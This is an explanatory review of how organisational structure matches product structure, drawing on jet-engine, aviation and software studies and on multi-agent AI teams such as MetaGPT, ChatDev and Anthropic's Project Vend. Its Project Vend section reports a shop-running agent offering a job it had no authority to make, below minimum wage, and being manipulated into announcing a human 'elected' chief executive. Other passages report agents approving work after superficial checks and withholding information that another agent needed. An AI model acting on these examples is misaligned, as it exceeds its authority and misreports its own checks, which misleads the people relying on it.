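Overall, teams discussed 72% of strong interfaces, the ones that mattered most, and 53% of weak ones. Across group boundaries, they discussed 54% of strong interfaces and 45% of weak ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Engineers later told the researchers that they had mistaken many strong interfaces with other groups for weak ones, so nobody had planned for them.

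Modularity may have made this worse. Two of the eight systems, including the one for external parts and controls, ran through the whole engine. Teams talked about 54% of the cross-boundary interfaces that involved these two, but only 36% of those between the other six, which were more self-contained. People who work on a well-separated module may get out of the habit of looking beyond it. The evidence for this is weaker than for the boundary effect, because the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for components that affect each other through a third component.

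### What the missed interfaces cost

Pratt & Whitney had tried to prevent such problems with a shared requirements document. Teams had to update it regularly, and managers hoped it would get them talking across groups. The results were mixed. One low-pressure turbine team realised that a test planned for the fan would send high loads through the engine, and that it needed to meet a fan team to estimate the effect. In two other cases, teams kept to the stated requirements and saw no need to talk, so they missed further loads passing between their components that the document didn't list. Those unchecked loads caused problems later.

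Missing a weak interface usually reduced performance or durability slightly, but even small losses can add up to a significant warranty expense over an engine's 25 to 30 years of service. Missing a strong one could be far more expensive. Sosa and colleagues describe two major setbacks, both between teams from different modular systems. In the first, excessive loads damaged hardware in early tests, and the company had to redesign components and rebuild test engines. In the second, excessive loads shortened the life of a critical component, but nobody noticed until the first engines had entered service. The second setback cost substantially more because it affected engines already in production.

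Even so, the project set new industry standards for development speed and cost. The study covers one project at one company and gives examples of damage but doesn't measure it systematically, so it can't show how much better the engine would have been if everyone had talked.

The article also does not report whether anyone faced consequences for the two setbacks, but it does report that for the next engine, managers set up new teams or extended the remit of existing ones to cover critical connections between systems, including the two behind the setbacks. One new team became responsible for the burner's effects on the parts downstream of it, and another for the loads that a broken fan blade would send through the engine.

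These connections now had owners. In the earlier project, six teams were responsible for the whole engine and talked to nearly everyone, but this wasn't enough, because their general responsibility didn't oblige them to check any particular load.

### The integrator that knows more than it makes

Creating a team for each known connection does nothing about the connections that nobody has found yet. The problem is harder when outside suppliers make many of the parts. *Knowledge specialization, organizational coupling, and the boundaries of the firm* (Brusoni, Prencipe and Pavitt, 2001) examines how firms dealt with it in aircraft engine control systems, which regulate things such as fuel flow. The systems integrator, the firm that puts the product together, divided the tasks among specialised suppliers but kept up its own knowledge of technologies that it no longer produced.

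Brusoni and colleagues give two reasons for a company to understand the components it buys, even though avoiding that work is part of the appeal of buying them. The technologies in a product develop at different speeds, so an advance in one can make it fit poorly with the rest. Some dependencies also appear only in the whole product, and nobody can predict them from the parts.

Extra knowledge could help an integrator catch a hidden dependency. Suppose a supplier offers a new control unit that adjusts the fuel flow faster than the old one. The unit meets its specification, but it also makes the turbine heat up faster, and the people who wrote the turbine's specification assumed the old unit. The supplier doesn't know about turbines, and the turbine's designers haven't heard about the new unit. An engineer at the integrator who knows only the two specifications will see that both parts comply,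 but one who understands both controls and turbines can ask how faster changes in fuel will affect the metal, order a test, and rewrite one specification before the engine flies.

An integrator can usually act on such a discovery, because it can change what it orders from its suppliers. It also has a strong reason to act, because it answers to the customer if the engine fails.

*Unpacking the Black Box of Modularity* (Brusoni and Prencipe, 2001) examined aircraft engines and chemical plants, both of which are modular products, and found that modular design was not enough to coordinate the work. Some management scholars had argued that modular design makes most of this coordination unnecessary, because suppliers who keep to the agreed interfaces will produce parts that fit. *Managing Knowledge in Loosely Coupled Networks* (Brusoni and Prencipe, 2001) argues that deciding whether to make or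 buy a product is separate from deciding whether to make or buy the knowledge behind it, so a firm can sensibly stop making a product but keep the knowledge in-house.

This research explains convincingly why integrators keep the extra knowledge, but it doesn't count how many dependencies they caught or missed. A firm can also call itself an integrator without having that knowledge. The University of Maryland's *Lessons from Boeing's 787 Dreamliner and 737 MAX* summarises a study of the 787 airliner, for which Boeing adopted a "system integrator" model and outsourced safety-critical structures around the world. The study attributes recurring defects, such as gaps in the fuselage, to light control over suppliers and Boeing's greater role in certifying its own work. Self-certification is an accountability problem because it weakens the outside forum that is supposed to ask questions.

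### Two grounded fleets

Integrators can miss things too, especially when they fall into the mirroring trap and rely on working relationships from an older product. According to Colfer and Baldwin, *Patterns of modularization* (Brusoni and Prencipe, 2011) showed that reliance on ties formed under a previous design led to two aircraft fleets being grounded for design flaws.

Colfer and Baldwin don't name the fleets, but judging from the circumstances, the engine was probably the Rolls-Royce Trent 700, built for the Airbus A330. Aviation Week's *Cathay Pacific, Dragonair Ground A330 Fleets For Engine Problems* reported that the two Hong Kong airlines voluntarily grounded their 15 A330s in May 1997 after repeated gearbox trouble.

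The fault lay in a gearbox that another company, Hispano-Suiza, made for the engine. The aviation news service FlightGlobal reported that the oil feed left a 20-millimetre gap between where the oil was injected and a bearing on the driveshaft. The bearing got too little oil, overheated and failed. FlightGlobal reported that on one flight out of Hong Kong, the failure stopped the driveshaft, which cut off the fuel and shut down the engine. The crew returned and landed using the other engine.

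People had missed how the bearing depended on the oil feed, and it took months to find this out. Cathay Pacific had its first shutdown in November 1996. The following spring, FlightGlobal reported that Rolls-Royce was still checking the oil and looking for a bad batch of bearings, though it doubted that the bearings were to blame. The eventual remedy was a Hispano-Suiza modification with an oil feed based on that of the larger Trent 800, a sister engine on which the problem had already been solved. FlightGlobal reported that the modification lowered operating temperatures by 30%.

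Rolls-Royce attributed the failures to a weakness in the original lubrication design. The news reports don't trace that weakness to particular engineers at either company or show that inherited ties caused it. The evidence for that link is Colfer and Baldwin's summary, which applies here only if it describes the same case.

It is much clearer who had to answer for the fault. A supplier had made the gearbox, but Rolls-Royce explained it in public and, as the South China Morning Post's *Rolls-Royce denies Trent order risk* reported, had to defend the engine's future orders. French and British regulators had to certify the modification before the airlines could rely on it. The airlines bore the cost first. FlightGlobal's *Trent trouble* put Cathay Pacific's possible loss at up to $19.4 million and said the carriers might seek compensation. Customers had one firm to turn to, whichever engineers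 had made the mistake. This is valuable, but it did not help anyone find the fault before the engines failed.

### Agents and the connections between their owners

A company that gives each AI agent a single owner is doing roughly what Pratt & Whitney did when it gave each engine component a single team. The engine project is a real case of the problem in the refund example, where every part had a clear owner but nobody was responsible for the connection between two parts. But it doesn't show that one agent working across several departments would do better.

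Engineers can also decide for themselves whom to talk to, which agents may not be able to do. The turbine team that worried about the fan test could arrange a meeting. Some of the other unexpected conversations at Pratt & Whitney began because engineers remembered trouble with earlier engines and went to ask about it. An agent can usually contact only the people, programs and other agents that its designer has connected it to. If the shop's notice agent finds two different email addresses for a customer, it may have no way to ask the head of intake which one is current, and may just pick one.

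A designer can provide a channel, for instance by letting each agent send questions to the owner of any data it uses. Someone must then be responsible for answering them. The agent must also recognise that there is something to ask. An agent told only to satisfy its written requirements is in much the same position as the two teams that kept to the requirements document.

Part of the engine study would be easier to repeat with agents. Sosa and colleagues had to survey dozens of teams to learn who talked to whom, but a good trace already records which agents exchanged information. A company could compare the trace with its list of known dependencies and investigate any unexpected exchanges. But the trace won't show a dependency that no agent has acted on, so the comparison will include it only if someone has already listed it.

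## Software teams, the code they write and its defects

Sosa and colleagues had to ask designers which engine parts depended on which, so the accuracy of their list depended on what the designers knew. Researchers who study software can find many dependencies in the code itself, and its version history records who changed each file and when. This lets them compare more products and people, and check whether a poor match between the structure of the code and that of the team goes with slower work or more defects.

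### The same product from two kinds of organisation

If Conway was right that an organisation shapes what it designs, two very different organisations should design the same product differently. *Exploring the Duality Between Product and Organizational Architectures* (MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak, 2012) tested this with pairs of programs that do the same job. One program in each pair came from an open-source community, whose volunteers worked for different employers in different places and had no formal authority over each other. GnuCash, for example, had 138 credited contributors from 76 organisations in 27 countries. The other came from a small team with one employer, usually at one site. Volunteers who rarely meet should find it hard to build parts that depend heavily on each other, so under Conway's hypothesis their programs should be more modular.

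Companies seldom let outsiders see their code, so for some pairs the researchers used the first version that a company had released publicly. For the database pair, they used Berkeley DB, which had an open licence but came from a handful of developers who worked closely together.

A tool extracted dependencies by reading source files and listing function calls. A function is a set of instructions for a specific task. If a function in one file calls a function in another, the first file depends on the second.

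A change can also spread along a chain of calls. Let $M$ be the matrix of direct dependencies, with a 1 in row $i$ and column $j$ if file $i$ depends on file $j$. Then $M^2$ shows the chains of two steps, $M^3$ the chains of three, and so on. The researchers combined these into a visibility matrix $V$, which has a 1 wherever a chain of any length leads from one file to another, and also on the diagonal, because a change to a file affects the file itself. The propagation cost of a program with $N$ files is the share of cells that contain a 1:

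$$\text{propagation cost} = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j} V_{ij}$$

In the researchers' example, file A depends on B and C, B on D, C on E, and E on F. These five direct dependencies create four indirect ones, and the matrix also counts each of the six files as depending on itself. Together they fill 15 of the 36 cells, so a change to a randomly chosen file could affect 42% of the files on average.

| Product | Open-source community | Small team |
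|---|---|---|
| **Personal finance** | GnuCash, 7.7% | MyBooks, 47.1% |
| **Word processor** | AbiWord, 8.3% | StarWriter, 41.8% |
| **Spreadsheet** | Gnumeric, 23.6% | StarCalc, 54.3% |
| **Operating system** | Linux, 7.2% | Solaris, 22.6% |
| **Operating system, similar size** | Linux, 7.2% | XNU, 24.8% |
| **Database** | MySQL, 11.3% | Berkeley DB, 43.2% |

The open-source program was more modular in every pair. GnuCash and MyBooks have almost the same number of files, but a change to one file could affect about 36 files in GnuCash and about 222 in MyBooks. Someone who has to approve a change and answer for its effects has a much easier job with GnuCash.

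MacCormack and colleagues report differences of up to a factor of eight. The widest gap within a single pair is about sixfold, so the higher figure probably compares programs from different pairs, such as StarCalc and Linux.

Gnumeric's propagation cost was less than half StarCalc's because fewer of its calls formed long chains. The number of direct calls doesn't explain the gap, since Gnumeric's files called each other slightly more densely than StarCalc's. Long chains are hard to see, and MacCormack and colleagues remark that the commercial managers they work with nearly always believe their designs are highly modular, the belief that leads to premature modularisation.

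It is less clear that the organisations caused the difference. Colleagues who sit together can easily borrow from each other's code, and the connections accumulate. But open-source founders may choose a modular design to attract volunteers, and volunteers may join only projects whose code they can understand one piece at a time. In that case, the code determined what kind of organisation grew around it. The comparison included only successful open-source projects, so it omits any tangled ones that failed to attract volunteers.

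Gnumeric was the least modular of the open-source programs, so the researchers looked into who had written it. One person had made almost 40% of the changes and four people about 70%, which makes Gnumeric more like the product of a small firm. This fits the hypothesis, but the least modular of the programs by small teams was StarCalc, which is also a spreadsheet, so spreadsheets may be hard to divide into modules whoever writes them.

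An AI agent that can edit every file is in a similar position to a close-knit team. A company that gives its agents a cross-cutting design might therefore get a more tangled program, though this study did not involve AI agents.

### Why studies of open-source projects disagree

These results seem to conflict with Colfer and Baldwin's review, in which most descriptive studies of open projects found no mirroring. The apparent conflict arises largely because the studies made different comparisons. MacCormack and colleagues compared whole organisations with whole products, to see whether a loosely organised community writes a loosely connected program. Most of the other studies asked whether particular people match particular modules. A project can easily have the first kind of match without the second.

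MacCormack and colleagues found a propagation cost below 1% in one version of the Apache web server, so the code was extremely modular, as they would expect from scattered volunteers. But Herbsleb reports in *Building a Socio-Technical Theory of Coordination* that a core group of about a dozen developers wrote most of Apache's new functions and that no one owned particular parts of the code. The core developers coordinated informally as one group, through mailing lists and votes. Many more people fixed bugs, which required much less coordination. *Coordination without discussion?* suggests that open-source developers also rely on stigmergy.

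Herbsleb and colleagues guessed that informal coordination would stop working once the core group grew beyond 10 to 15 people. They then studied Mozilla, a larger project with a larger core group, and found that it enforced code ownership.

Accountability depends on how people are matched to modules. Apache's modular code made the effects of a change easier to contain, but it didn't determine who had to answer for a given module. A company whose agents share a modular code base would still have to appoint owners for the modules.

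### Congruence, task time and defects

Congruence is the share of required links between people that actually exist. Researchers can use it to test whether the match between people and modules affects the work. In *Coordination Breakdowns and Their Impact on Development Productivity and Software Failures*, Cataldo and Herbsleb calculated it for thousands of tasks at two companies. In the first, 114 developers at three North American sites worked on a data storage product over 39 months. In the second, 380 developers at eight sites in Europe and India wrote software for cars over 65 months.

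The researchers treated two files as dependent if developers had previously changed both for the same task. This method can reveal dependencies that involve no function call, for example when one file writes dates in a format that another file has to read. But it misses a dependency until somebody has changed both files for the same task.

The researchers counted two developers as tied if they belonged to the same team, and calculated ties separately for those at the same site. At the first company, they also checked who had commented on the same task and who had discussed it in the company's chat channels.

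Tasks with higher congruence took less time at both companies, even after the researchers allowed for factors such as the size of the change and the developers' experience. Betz, Moss and colleagues, in *An Evolutionary Perspective on Socio-Technical Congruence*, report a 32% reduction at the first company when developers coordinated with the people they needed to. Each kind of tie had a fairly small effect, but together they mattered more than most other measured factors, though less than experience.

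Files with higher congruence were also less likely to need repairs for defects. At the first company, moving from the lowest to the highest team congruence observed (0.16 to 0.42) lowered the estimated probability of a defect by 18.6%. At the second, a much larger move, from 0.01 to 0.89, lowered it by only 7.6%. The second company had a more mature product and stricter procedures, which may have caught some of the problems that poor coordination causes.

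These are correlations, and tasks that fit within one team may be easier in ways that the researchers couldn't measure. Other studies had less favourable results. Betz and colleagues describe a project with 151 developers in which higher congruence went with more success in continuous builds, which routinely assemble a working program from recent changes, but less success in integration builds, which combine the work of several teams. *In Search of Socio-Technical Congruence*, which found no detectable benefit from following Conway's law, covered 25 large open-source projects and measured bugs and churn, the amount of code that developers rewrite.

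Congruence may matter less in open-source projects because developers can coordinate through the code without talking. But the researchers also defined congruence differently, which may explain part of the difference in results. For a company with ordinary departments and deadlines, the two commercial projects are probably the better guide.

### Divided ownership in Windows Vista

In *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality*, Nagappan, Murphy and Basili asked whether the structure of the organisation behind a piece of software could predict its failures. They studied Windows Vista, which had more than 50 million lines of code, written by several thousand engineers and compiled into 3,404 files called binaries. They compared each binary's failures in the first six months after release with eight measures of who had worked on it.

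Three of the measures count the engineers who edited the binary, the engineers among them who had since left the company, and the edits made to the binary. The other five concern divided ownership. Nagappan and colleagues illustrate them with an invented company of 100 people in three divisions, where 32 engineers made 250 edits to one binary.

| What the measure records | In the example |
|---|---|
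| **Level of the manager whose staff made over 75% of the edits** | two levels below a division head (190 of 250 edits) |
| **Share of the division that reports to this manager** | 7 of 30 people |
| **Share of edits from the owning division** | 200 of 250 |
| **Share of the editing engineers who report to this manager** | 5 of 32 |
| **Divisions that made more than 10% of the edits** | 2 |

The measures can give conflicting results. The binary in the example has a clear owner by number of edits, but 27 of the 32 engineers who changed it work for somebody else. This is why the researchers wanted several measures.

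They used two thirds of the binaries to build a statistical model and the rest to test it, and repeated this with 50 random splits of the data. Of the binaries that the model labelled failure-prone, 86.2% were, and it found 84.0% of all the failure-prone ones. The next best model, based on churn, scored 78.6% and 79.9%. A model based on how thoroughly engineers had tested the code came close on the first measure, at 83.8%, but found only 54.4% of the failure-prone binaries. Models based on the code's complexity, its dependencies and the bugs found before release also did worse.

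The prediction is impressive, and a manager could use it to decide what to test most carefully, but it doesn't show that Microsoft would have had fewer failures if it had reorganised its engineers. When a binary keeps breaking, engineers from other divisions come to repair it, and each repair counts as an edit, so the defects cause the divided ownership. A binary that much of Windows depends on may also be both hard to get right and of interest to many divisions. Giving it to one manager would improve its scores without removing any dependencies, and the other divisions would have to ask that manager's team for every change they needed. The accuracy figures are also for all eight measures combined, so they don't show how much divided ownership contributed.

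"Ownership" here also differs from accountability. Nagappan and colleagues inferred the owner from the edits, and the manager they identified may never have had to explain a failure to anyone. The distinction would matter even more with AI agents. If one agent makes every edit on instructions from four departments, the edit history shows only one editor. Depending on where the agent sits in the organisation chart, the binary could score perfectly on all five measures of ownership while four people disagree about what the agent should do.

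### The match gets worse over time

A company can also lose a good match over time. Cataldo and Herbsleb found that team congruence declined markedly during both projects, because more and more of the required links ran between teams. In an average month, a developer at the first company needed to coordinate with about 27 people, 3 of them new since the month before. At the second company, about 5 of 26 were new. Some of the new links between teams connected developers whose work had not been interdependent for at least three months, so they couldn't rely on a recent working relationship.

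A small group handled this much better than everyone else. At the first company, 18 of the 114 developers made half the changes. Their tasks involved other teams more often, and over time they became good at reaching the right people through chat and comments on tasks. The other developers used the same tools but seemed not to talk to the right people. The company had in effect arrived at partial mirroring, since each component still belonged to a single team.

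*Why Do Product and Organizational Architectures Misalign?* (2017) studies the causes of mismatch in a single business program over 60 months and 13 versions. It counts a mismatch when parts in two modules depend on each other but the organisation has no corresponding tie. Mismatch grew when engineers worked on routine tasks, when they were at different sites, and as the deadline for a new version approached.

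Distance and deadlines understandably discourage people from talking. The effect of routine tasks is more surprising, but perhaps engineers see no need to discuss work they have done many times before. If so, companies should be careful when they give agents routine work, which is an obvious thing to hand over, because the agents' owners may have few conversations in which somebody might mention that a dependency has changed.

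The results also depended on how the program was divided into modules. The researchers first used the engineers' own grouping of the program's parts, then an algorithm that groups parts that have many dependencies on each other. With the algorithm's modules, mismatch increased when engineers worked on innovative tasks. The researchers think the engineers had an imperfect idea of where the modules were and therefore paid attention to the wrong dependencies. A company that checks its agents' work against its own chart of modules could make the same mistake without detecting it.

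### Asking an AI tool instead of a colleague

When people stop talking informally, they can miss "unknown unknowns", the important facts that they don't know they lack. Herbsleb spent years studying Lucent, a maker of telephone equipment, after it had spread its software projects across several sites. Tasks that involved more than one site took about two and a half times as long as similar tasks at one site, mainly because they drew in more people. Developers often didn't know who was responsible for what at the other sites. They also had almost none of the regular informal conversation that can bring out unknown unknowns.

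AI tools could reduce such conversation even among people who share an office. *At What Cost?* (2026) warns that developers may turn to AI instead of colleagues to solve problems, and that teams may then struggle to keep a shared understanding of why they designed the software as they did.

A developer who wants to change how a program stores addresses might ask a colleague how to do it, and the colleague might add that the mailing program reads the same field. An AI tool with access to all the code might also detect this, and might well be more thorough. But the conversation also alerts the colleague to the change, so they can object or prepare. If the developer asks only the tool, the colleague won't hear about the change unless somebody passes the question on. The tool also can't detect a dependency that exists only in an unwritten plan.

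In *When AI Joins the Team!*, Annunziata, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) looked at this possibility by surveying 152 software professionals in 28 countries, all of whom used AI tools in their work. They asked how well respondents understood what AI could and couldn't do compared with their own expertise, and how often they sought help from colleagues and shared knowledge with them.

Respondents with a better understanding of AI's strengths and limits consulted colleagues more often. We would expect the opposite if AI were simply replacing colleagues. The standardised coefficient was 0.25, meaning that a rise of one standard deviation in understanding went with a rise of a quarter of a standard deviation in consultation. People who consulted colleagues more also reported that knowledge was less likely to get stuck with a few members of the team.

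A separate part of the survey covered coordination, such as attending meetings and adapting to changes in the team. Respondents who had worked AI more smoothly into their routine coordinated with colleagues about as often as the others and reported less fragmented communication.

This is mildly reassuring but not conclusive. The question about expertise measured how discerningly people used AI, not how much they used it. The result also means that people with a poor sense of AI's limits consulted colleagues less, and they are the most likely to accept a wrong answer. Everyone in the sample used AI for at least about half their work, so there were no non-users to compare them with, and Annunziata and colleagues surveyed each person only once. Answers within the short sets of questions behind the main result were also not very consistent with each other, scoring about 0.4 to 0.5 on a common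 measure of consistency for which researchers usually want 0.7.

A survey of this kind also can't detect hidden dependencies. A team might be happy with its communication and still miss a conversation that would have prevented a defect, much as some of the engine teams did.

Researchers don't yet know whether AI removes the ties through which people used to find dependencies. Cataldo and Herbsleb's method could help them find out. They could follow teams that adopt AI tools at different times and check whether developers whose files later turn out to depend on each other had been in contact beforehand. If such contact falls after adoption and defects between modules rise, the tools are probably replacing useful conversations, but if defects don't rise, the tools may be finding the dependencies themselves.

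## Agent teams given the job titles of a company

In 2023, two research groups built MetaGPT and ChatDev, software teams made up entirely of AI agents. The groups gave the agents the job titles of a software company and had them turn a short request into a working program. Many later designs either build on these systems or react against them. Both systems imitate an organisation chart, so they offer some evidence on whether the imitation helps agents do good work. They don't show whether each agent should have its own owner, because every agent works for whoever typed the request.

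### How MetaGPT turns a request into a program

In *MetaGPT*, Hong, Zhuge and colleagues (2023) turned a software company's standard operating procedures into instructions for five agents that work in a fixed order. These procedures are written routines that specify who does each task and in what form they pass on the result.

Suppose a user asks for a small game. The product manager agent, which can search the web, writes a requirements document that describes what players should be able to do. The architect agent turns this into a technical design that lists the files and defines how the parts connect. The project manager agent divides the design into tasks, the engineer agent writes the code, and the quality assurance agent writes tests for it.

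The agents communicate through documents instead of chatting. Each one posts documents in a set format to a shared pool and subscribes to the kinds its role needs. The architect, for instance, follows the requirements document and mostly ignores the test reports. An agent starts work once everything it depends on has arrived. The system's designers therefore have to decide in advance which role depends on which. If they overlook a dependency, the relevant document will still be in the pool, but the agent that needs it won't be directed to read it.

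Early versions let errors through because the agents reviewed the code without running it. Hong and colleagues then had the engineer agent run its code, compare any errors with the requirements and the design, and try again up to three times.

### How ChatDev does it

*ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) has the agents talk to each other instead. It divides design, coding and testing into subtasks and assigns two agents to each. One gives instructions and the other proposes solutions until they agree. *Think-on-Process* (2024) counts seven job titles in ChatDev and reports that the design phase pairs a chief executive with a chief technology officer. A programmer agent then writes the code and fills in missing parts. A reviewer agent reads the code and asks for changes, and a tester agent runs it and reports errors. A subtask ends after ten rounds of conversation, or earlier if two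 revisions in a row leave the code unchanged.

Language models sometimes hallucinate (produce false or unusable output), and vague instructions make this more likely. ChatDev therefore has the second agent ask for details, such as the exact name of a software package the program needs, before it answers.

Only the agreed solution passes to the next phase. This gives each agent less to read, but the programmer agent never sees which options the two chief officers rejected, or why.

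### What the job titles contributed

Both groups tested what happened without some of the roles. Hong and colleagues removed agents from MetaGPT and tested it, apparently on just two tasks. They scored how well each program ran, from 1 (not at all) to 4 (flawlessly), and counted the corrections a person had to make.

| Agents | Human corrections | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Engineer only** | 10 | 1.0 | $0.92 |
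| **With product manager** | 6.5 | 2.0 | $1.06 |
| **With product manager and architect** | 4.0 | 2.5 | $1.20 |
| **With product manager and project manager** | 3.5 | 2.0 | $1.25 |
| **With all three** | 2.5 | 4.0 | $1.39 |

The full team did much better and cost only 47 cents more. But each role also adds a document and a planning step, so the job titles may not have caused any of the gain. One agent that wrote the same four documents in the same order might do just as well.

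Qian and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the roles. They kept ChatDev's phases but deleted the role descriptions from the agents' instructions. The share of programs that ran fell from 88% to 58%, and a combined quality score fell from 0.40 to 0.22, the largest drop from any component they removed. They attribute this mainly to the instructions in the descriptions rather than to the job titles. The programmer's description included a preference for graphical interfaces, and without it the agent wrote only programs that run from a command line. Likewise, a reviewer agent described as careful about bugs found more of them. A designer could give the same instructions to an agent with no title.

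Each group also found that its own system beat the other's. On seven tasks, Hong and colleagues gave MetaGPT's programs an average score of 3.75 out of 4 and ChatDev's 2.25. In Qian and colleagues' test, 88% of ChatDev's programs ran, but only 41% of MetaGPT's did. The groups used different tasks and measures, so the results don't show which system is better. Qian and colleagues also tested GPT-Engineer, a simple single-agent system, and MetaGPT scored barely higher than it on quality (0.15 against 0.14). ChatDev did clearly better than both, but it processed about three times as much text as GPT-Engineer and took more than nine times as long.

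All these results come from old models. *Two Calls Beat Five Agents* (2026) points out that researchers tested the early role-based systems only with GPT-3.5-class or GPT-4-class models.

Later designs varied. AutoGen lets developers define their own agents and conversations, in contrast to the fixed structure of MetaGPT and ChatDev (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). Other designs kept the roles but added an explicit map of dependencies. MAGIS and CodeR combine roles with a graph of tasks (*Harness Engineering*, 2026), and AgileCoder tracks dependencies in the code as it changes (*Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle*, 2026). This is closer to Thompson's approach of first finding out what depends on what. Some systems, such as Claude Code and SWE-agent, don't divide the work at all and run a single agent in a loop.

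### How seven multi-agent systems failed

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied failures in seven systems, including MetaGPT and ChatDev. Human experts read about 150 traces and built a list of failure types from what they found, rather than from a theory. The final list has 14 types in three groups.

To check that the definitions were clear, several experts labelled the same traces separately, discussed their disagreements and revised the wording. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

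$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of labels on which two people agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 94% of labels and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.88. The experts also reached 0.88, which is high, but they had already discussed the definitions at length. An AI model then labelled a much larger set of 1,642 traces. Its agreement with the human experts was 0.77, which is good, but the totals may still contain errors.

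| Group | Share of failures | Most common type |
|---|---|---|
| **Specification and system design** | 44% | repeating a finished step (15.7%) |
| **Coordination between agents** | 32% | acting against the agent's own stated reasoning (13.2%) |
| **Checking the result** | 24% | checking incorrectly (9.1%) |

*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) quotes somewhat different shares of 42%, 37% and 21%, which come from an earlier version of the study with just over 200 traces.

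These percentages are shares of the failures that the labellers found, not of the systems' runs, and one run can contain several failures. The "specification" group includes agents that repeat steps and agents that don't recognise when to stop (12.4%), although its name suggests badly written requirements. Agents mostly kept to their assigned roles, and only 1.5% of failures involved an agent disobeying its role.

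### Failures at handoffs between roles

Much of what Cemri and colleagues count as coordination failure happens inside a single agent. For example, an agent that decides on one action and then takes another would make the same mistake working alone. The failures that clearly involve handoffs between agents are failing to ask for clarification (6.8%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%) and withholding information another agent needs (0.85%). Together these are roughly a tenth of all failures, far less than the headline figure of 32%.

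One trace shows how two of them can combine. A supervisor agent asked a second agent to log in to a phone account. The second agent had access to instructions that the username must be a phone number, but it didn't pass this on. The supervisor never asked what was wrong with the username it had supplied, and it gave up after several exchanges. The username format was a hidden dependency, like the email address in the refund example. Anyone who reads the full trace afterwards can find it easily.

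Checking is also a handoff, because one agent must decide whether another's work is good enough to pass on. In ChatDev, an agent approved a chess program after checking the code superficially, without testing whether the game followed the rules of chess. Incomplete and incorrect checks account for another 17% of failures. Together with the first three types, they bring the share of failures that arise at handoffs to somewhat more than a quarter.

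Researchers have since seen similar problems elsewhere. *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (2026) ran the original MetaGPT and found that files ended up where the architect agent had planned them rather than where the task required them. Each role had worked from the previous role's output instead of looking at the shared workspace. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chain of forecasting agents in which the later ones gave a confident probability without checking that the earlier ones had found substantial evidence.

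Cemri and colleagues tried two fixes for ChatDev. The chief product officer agent sometimes ended a discussion and made the decision itself, so they changed the instructions to give the chief executive agent the final say. This raised the success rate on a set of small programming tasks from 25.0% to 34.4%. In a separate change, they had the agents keep revising until the chief technology officer agent confirmed that they had dealt with every review comment, up to a maximum number of rounds. The success rate with this change was 40.6%.

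This may not be evidence for hierarchy, because both changes also make it harder for the agents to stop too early, and an agent called "final check" could presumably do that as well as one called "chief technology officer". Even with the more effective change, ChatDev failed at most of the tasks. Single changes may have limited effect because one failure can have several interacting causes, as *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) finds. The paper therefore allows more than one label for each failed run.

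### A chief executive for Anthropic's office shop

An agent running a shop has to deal with customers who argue, unlike an agent in a benchmark that only checks whether a program runs. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and its partner Andon Labs had a Claude-based agent called Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claudius lost money, partly because staff talked it into selling goods at a loss.

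Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that in the second phase, the company switched to newer models, gave Claudius better tools for tracking stock and researching prices, and added two agents. Clothius designed and ordered custom merchandise, and Seymour Cash was the chief executive. Seymour Cash set targets for Claudius, such as selling 100 items in a week. Claudius had to report to Seymour Cash in a shared chat channel and get its approval for financial decisions.

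After the chief executive agent arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and Claudius gave away half as many items. The agent turned down more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently, but it approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both gave up all the revenue from a sale, while a discount gives up only part of it. Measuring only discounts would therefore have made the supervision look more effective than it was.

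The shop did start to make money, but Anthropic thinks this may have happened in spite of the chief executive agent. It is hard to know, because the models, tools and instructions changed over the same period. Anthropic says one of the most effective changes was a procedure that required Claudius to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before quoting them to a customer, which made its offers less generous and more realistic. Clothius also helped, which Anthropic attributes partly to the clear division of work between it and Claudius. This is modest evidence for dividing agents' work by task, but not for putting one agent in charge of another.

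Claudius and the chief executive agent used the same underlying model, so they shared many blind spots, which Anthropic identifies as a weakness in the supervision. They also spent some nights exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence" until Anthropic changed their instructions.

People had to step in at several points:

- An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents were ready to agree. Another member of staff told them that a US law of 1958 bans onion futures, and the chief executive agent cancelled the plan.
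- After someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security officer for $10 an hour. A different employee pointed out that it had no authority to hire anyone and that the offer was below California's minimum wage.
- During a vote on the chief executive agent's name, a member of staff convinced Claudius, without evidence, that their whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg", which a colleague called Mihir had suggested. The same person then proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir". Claudius seemed to confuse naming the agent with choosing a chief executive, and announced that Mihir had been elected to the job. The people overseeing the project had to reverse this.

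In the first two cases, colleagues who didn't supervise the agents stepped in because they saw the conversation and happened to know the relevant rule, much like the well-informed engineers in partial mirroring. This worked in an office full of people who were watching the shop for fun, but a company that runs hundreds of such agents can't rely on someone with the right knowledge happening to see each conversation.

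### The argument that AI models don't need human divisions of work

These cases suggest that human job titles add less than their designers hoped. Wang and colleagues go further in *Escaping the Anthropomorphic Trap*, and argue that human divisions of work make agents worse. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. People can keep only a few things in mind at once. The psychologist George Miller put the number at about seven in 1956. Engineers divide programs into modules, and companies divide work into jobs, mainly so that nobody has to think about everything.
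2. AI models have different limits. They can take in very large amounts of text at once, up to millions of words or parts of words, but they keep no lasting memory of their own once a session ends.
3. Copying human divisions therefore saves little attention and loses information. A module boundary hides code that the model could have read, and a handoff reduces what one agent has worked out to a short message in ordinary language.
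4. Human teams can cope with such losses because their members remember past decisions and object when something looks wrong. Agents lack that shared history, so they guess or accept what they receive.

Wang and colleagues' main example is a false specification in a team like ChatDev, which leads the system to deliver what they call "a beautifully engineered delusion". A user makes a vague request. The product manager agent, which has no information about what the project is for, turns it into a detailed description of a feature that nobody wanted. The developer agent has no history that would lead it to object, so it builds the feature very well. The quality assurance agent tests the program against the specification, and the program passes.

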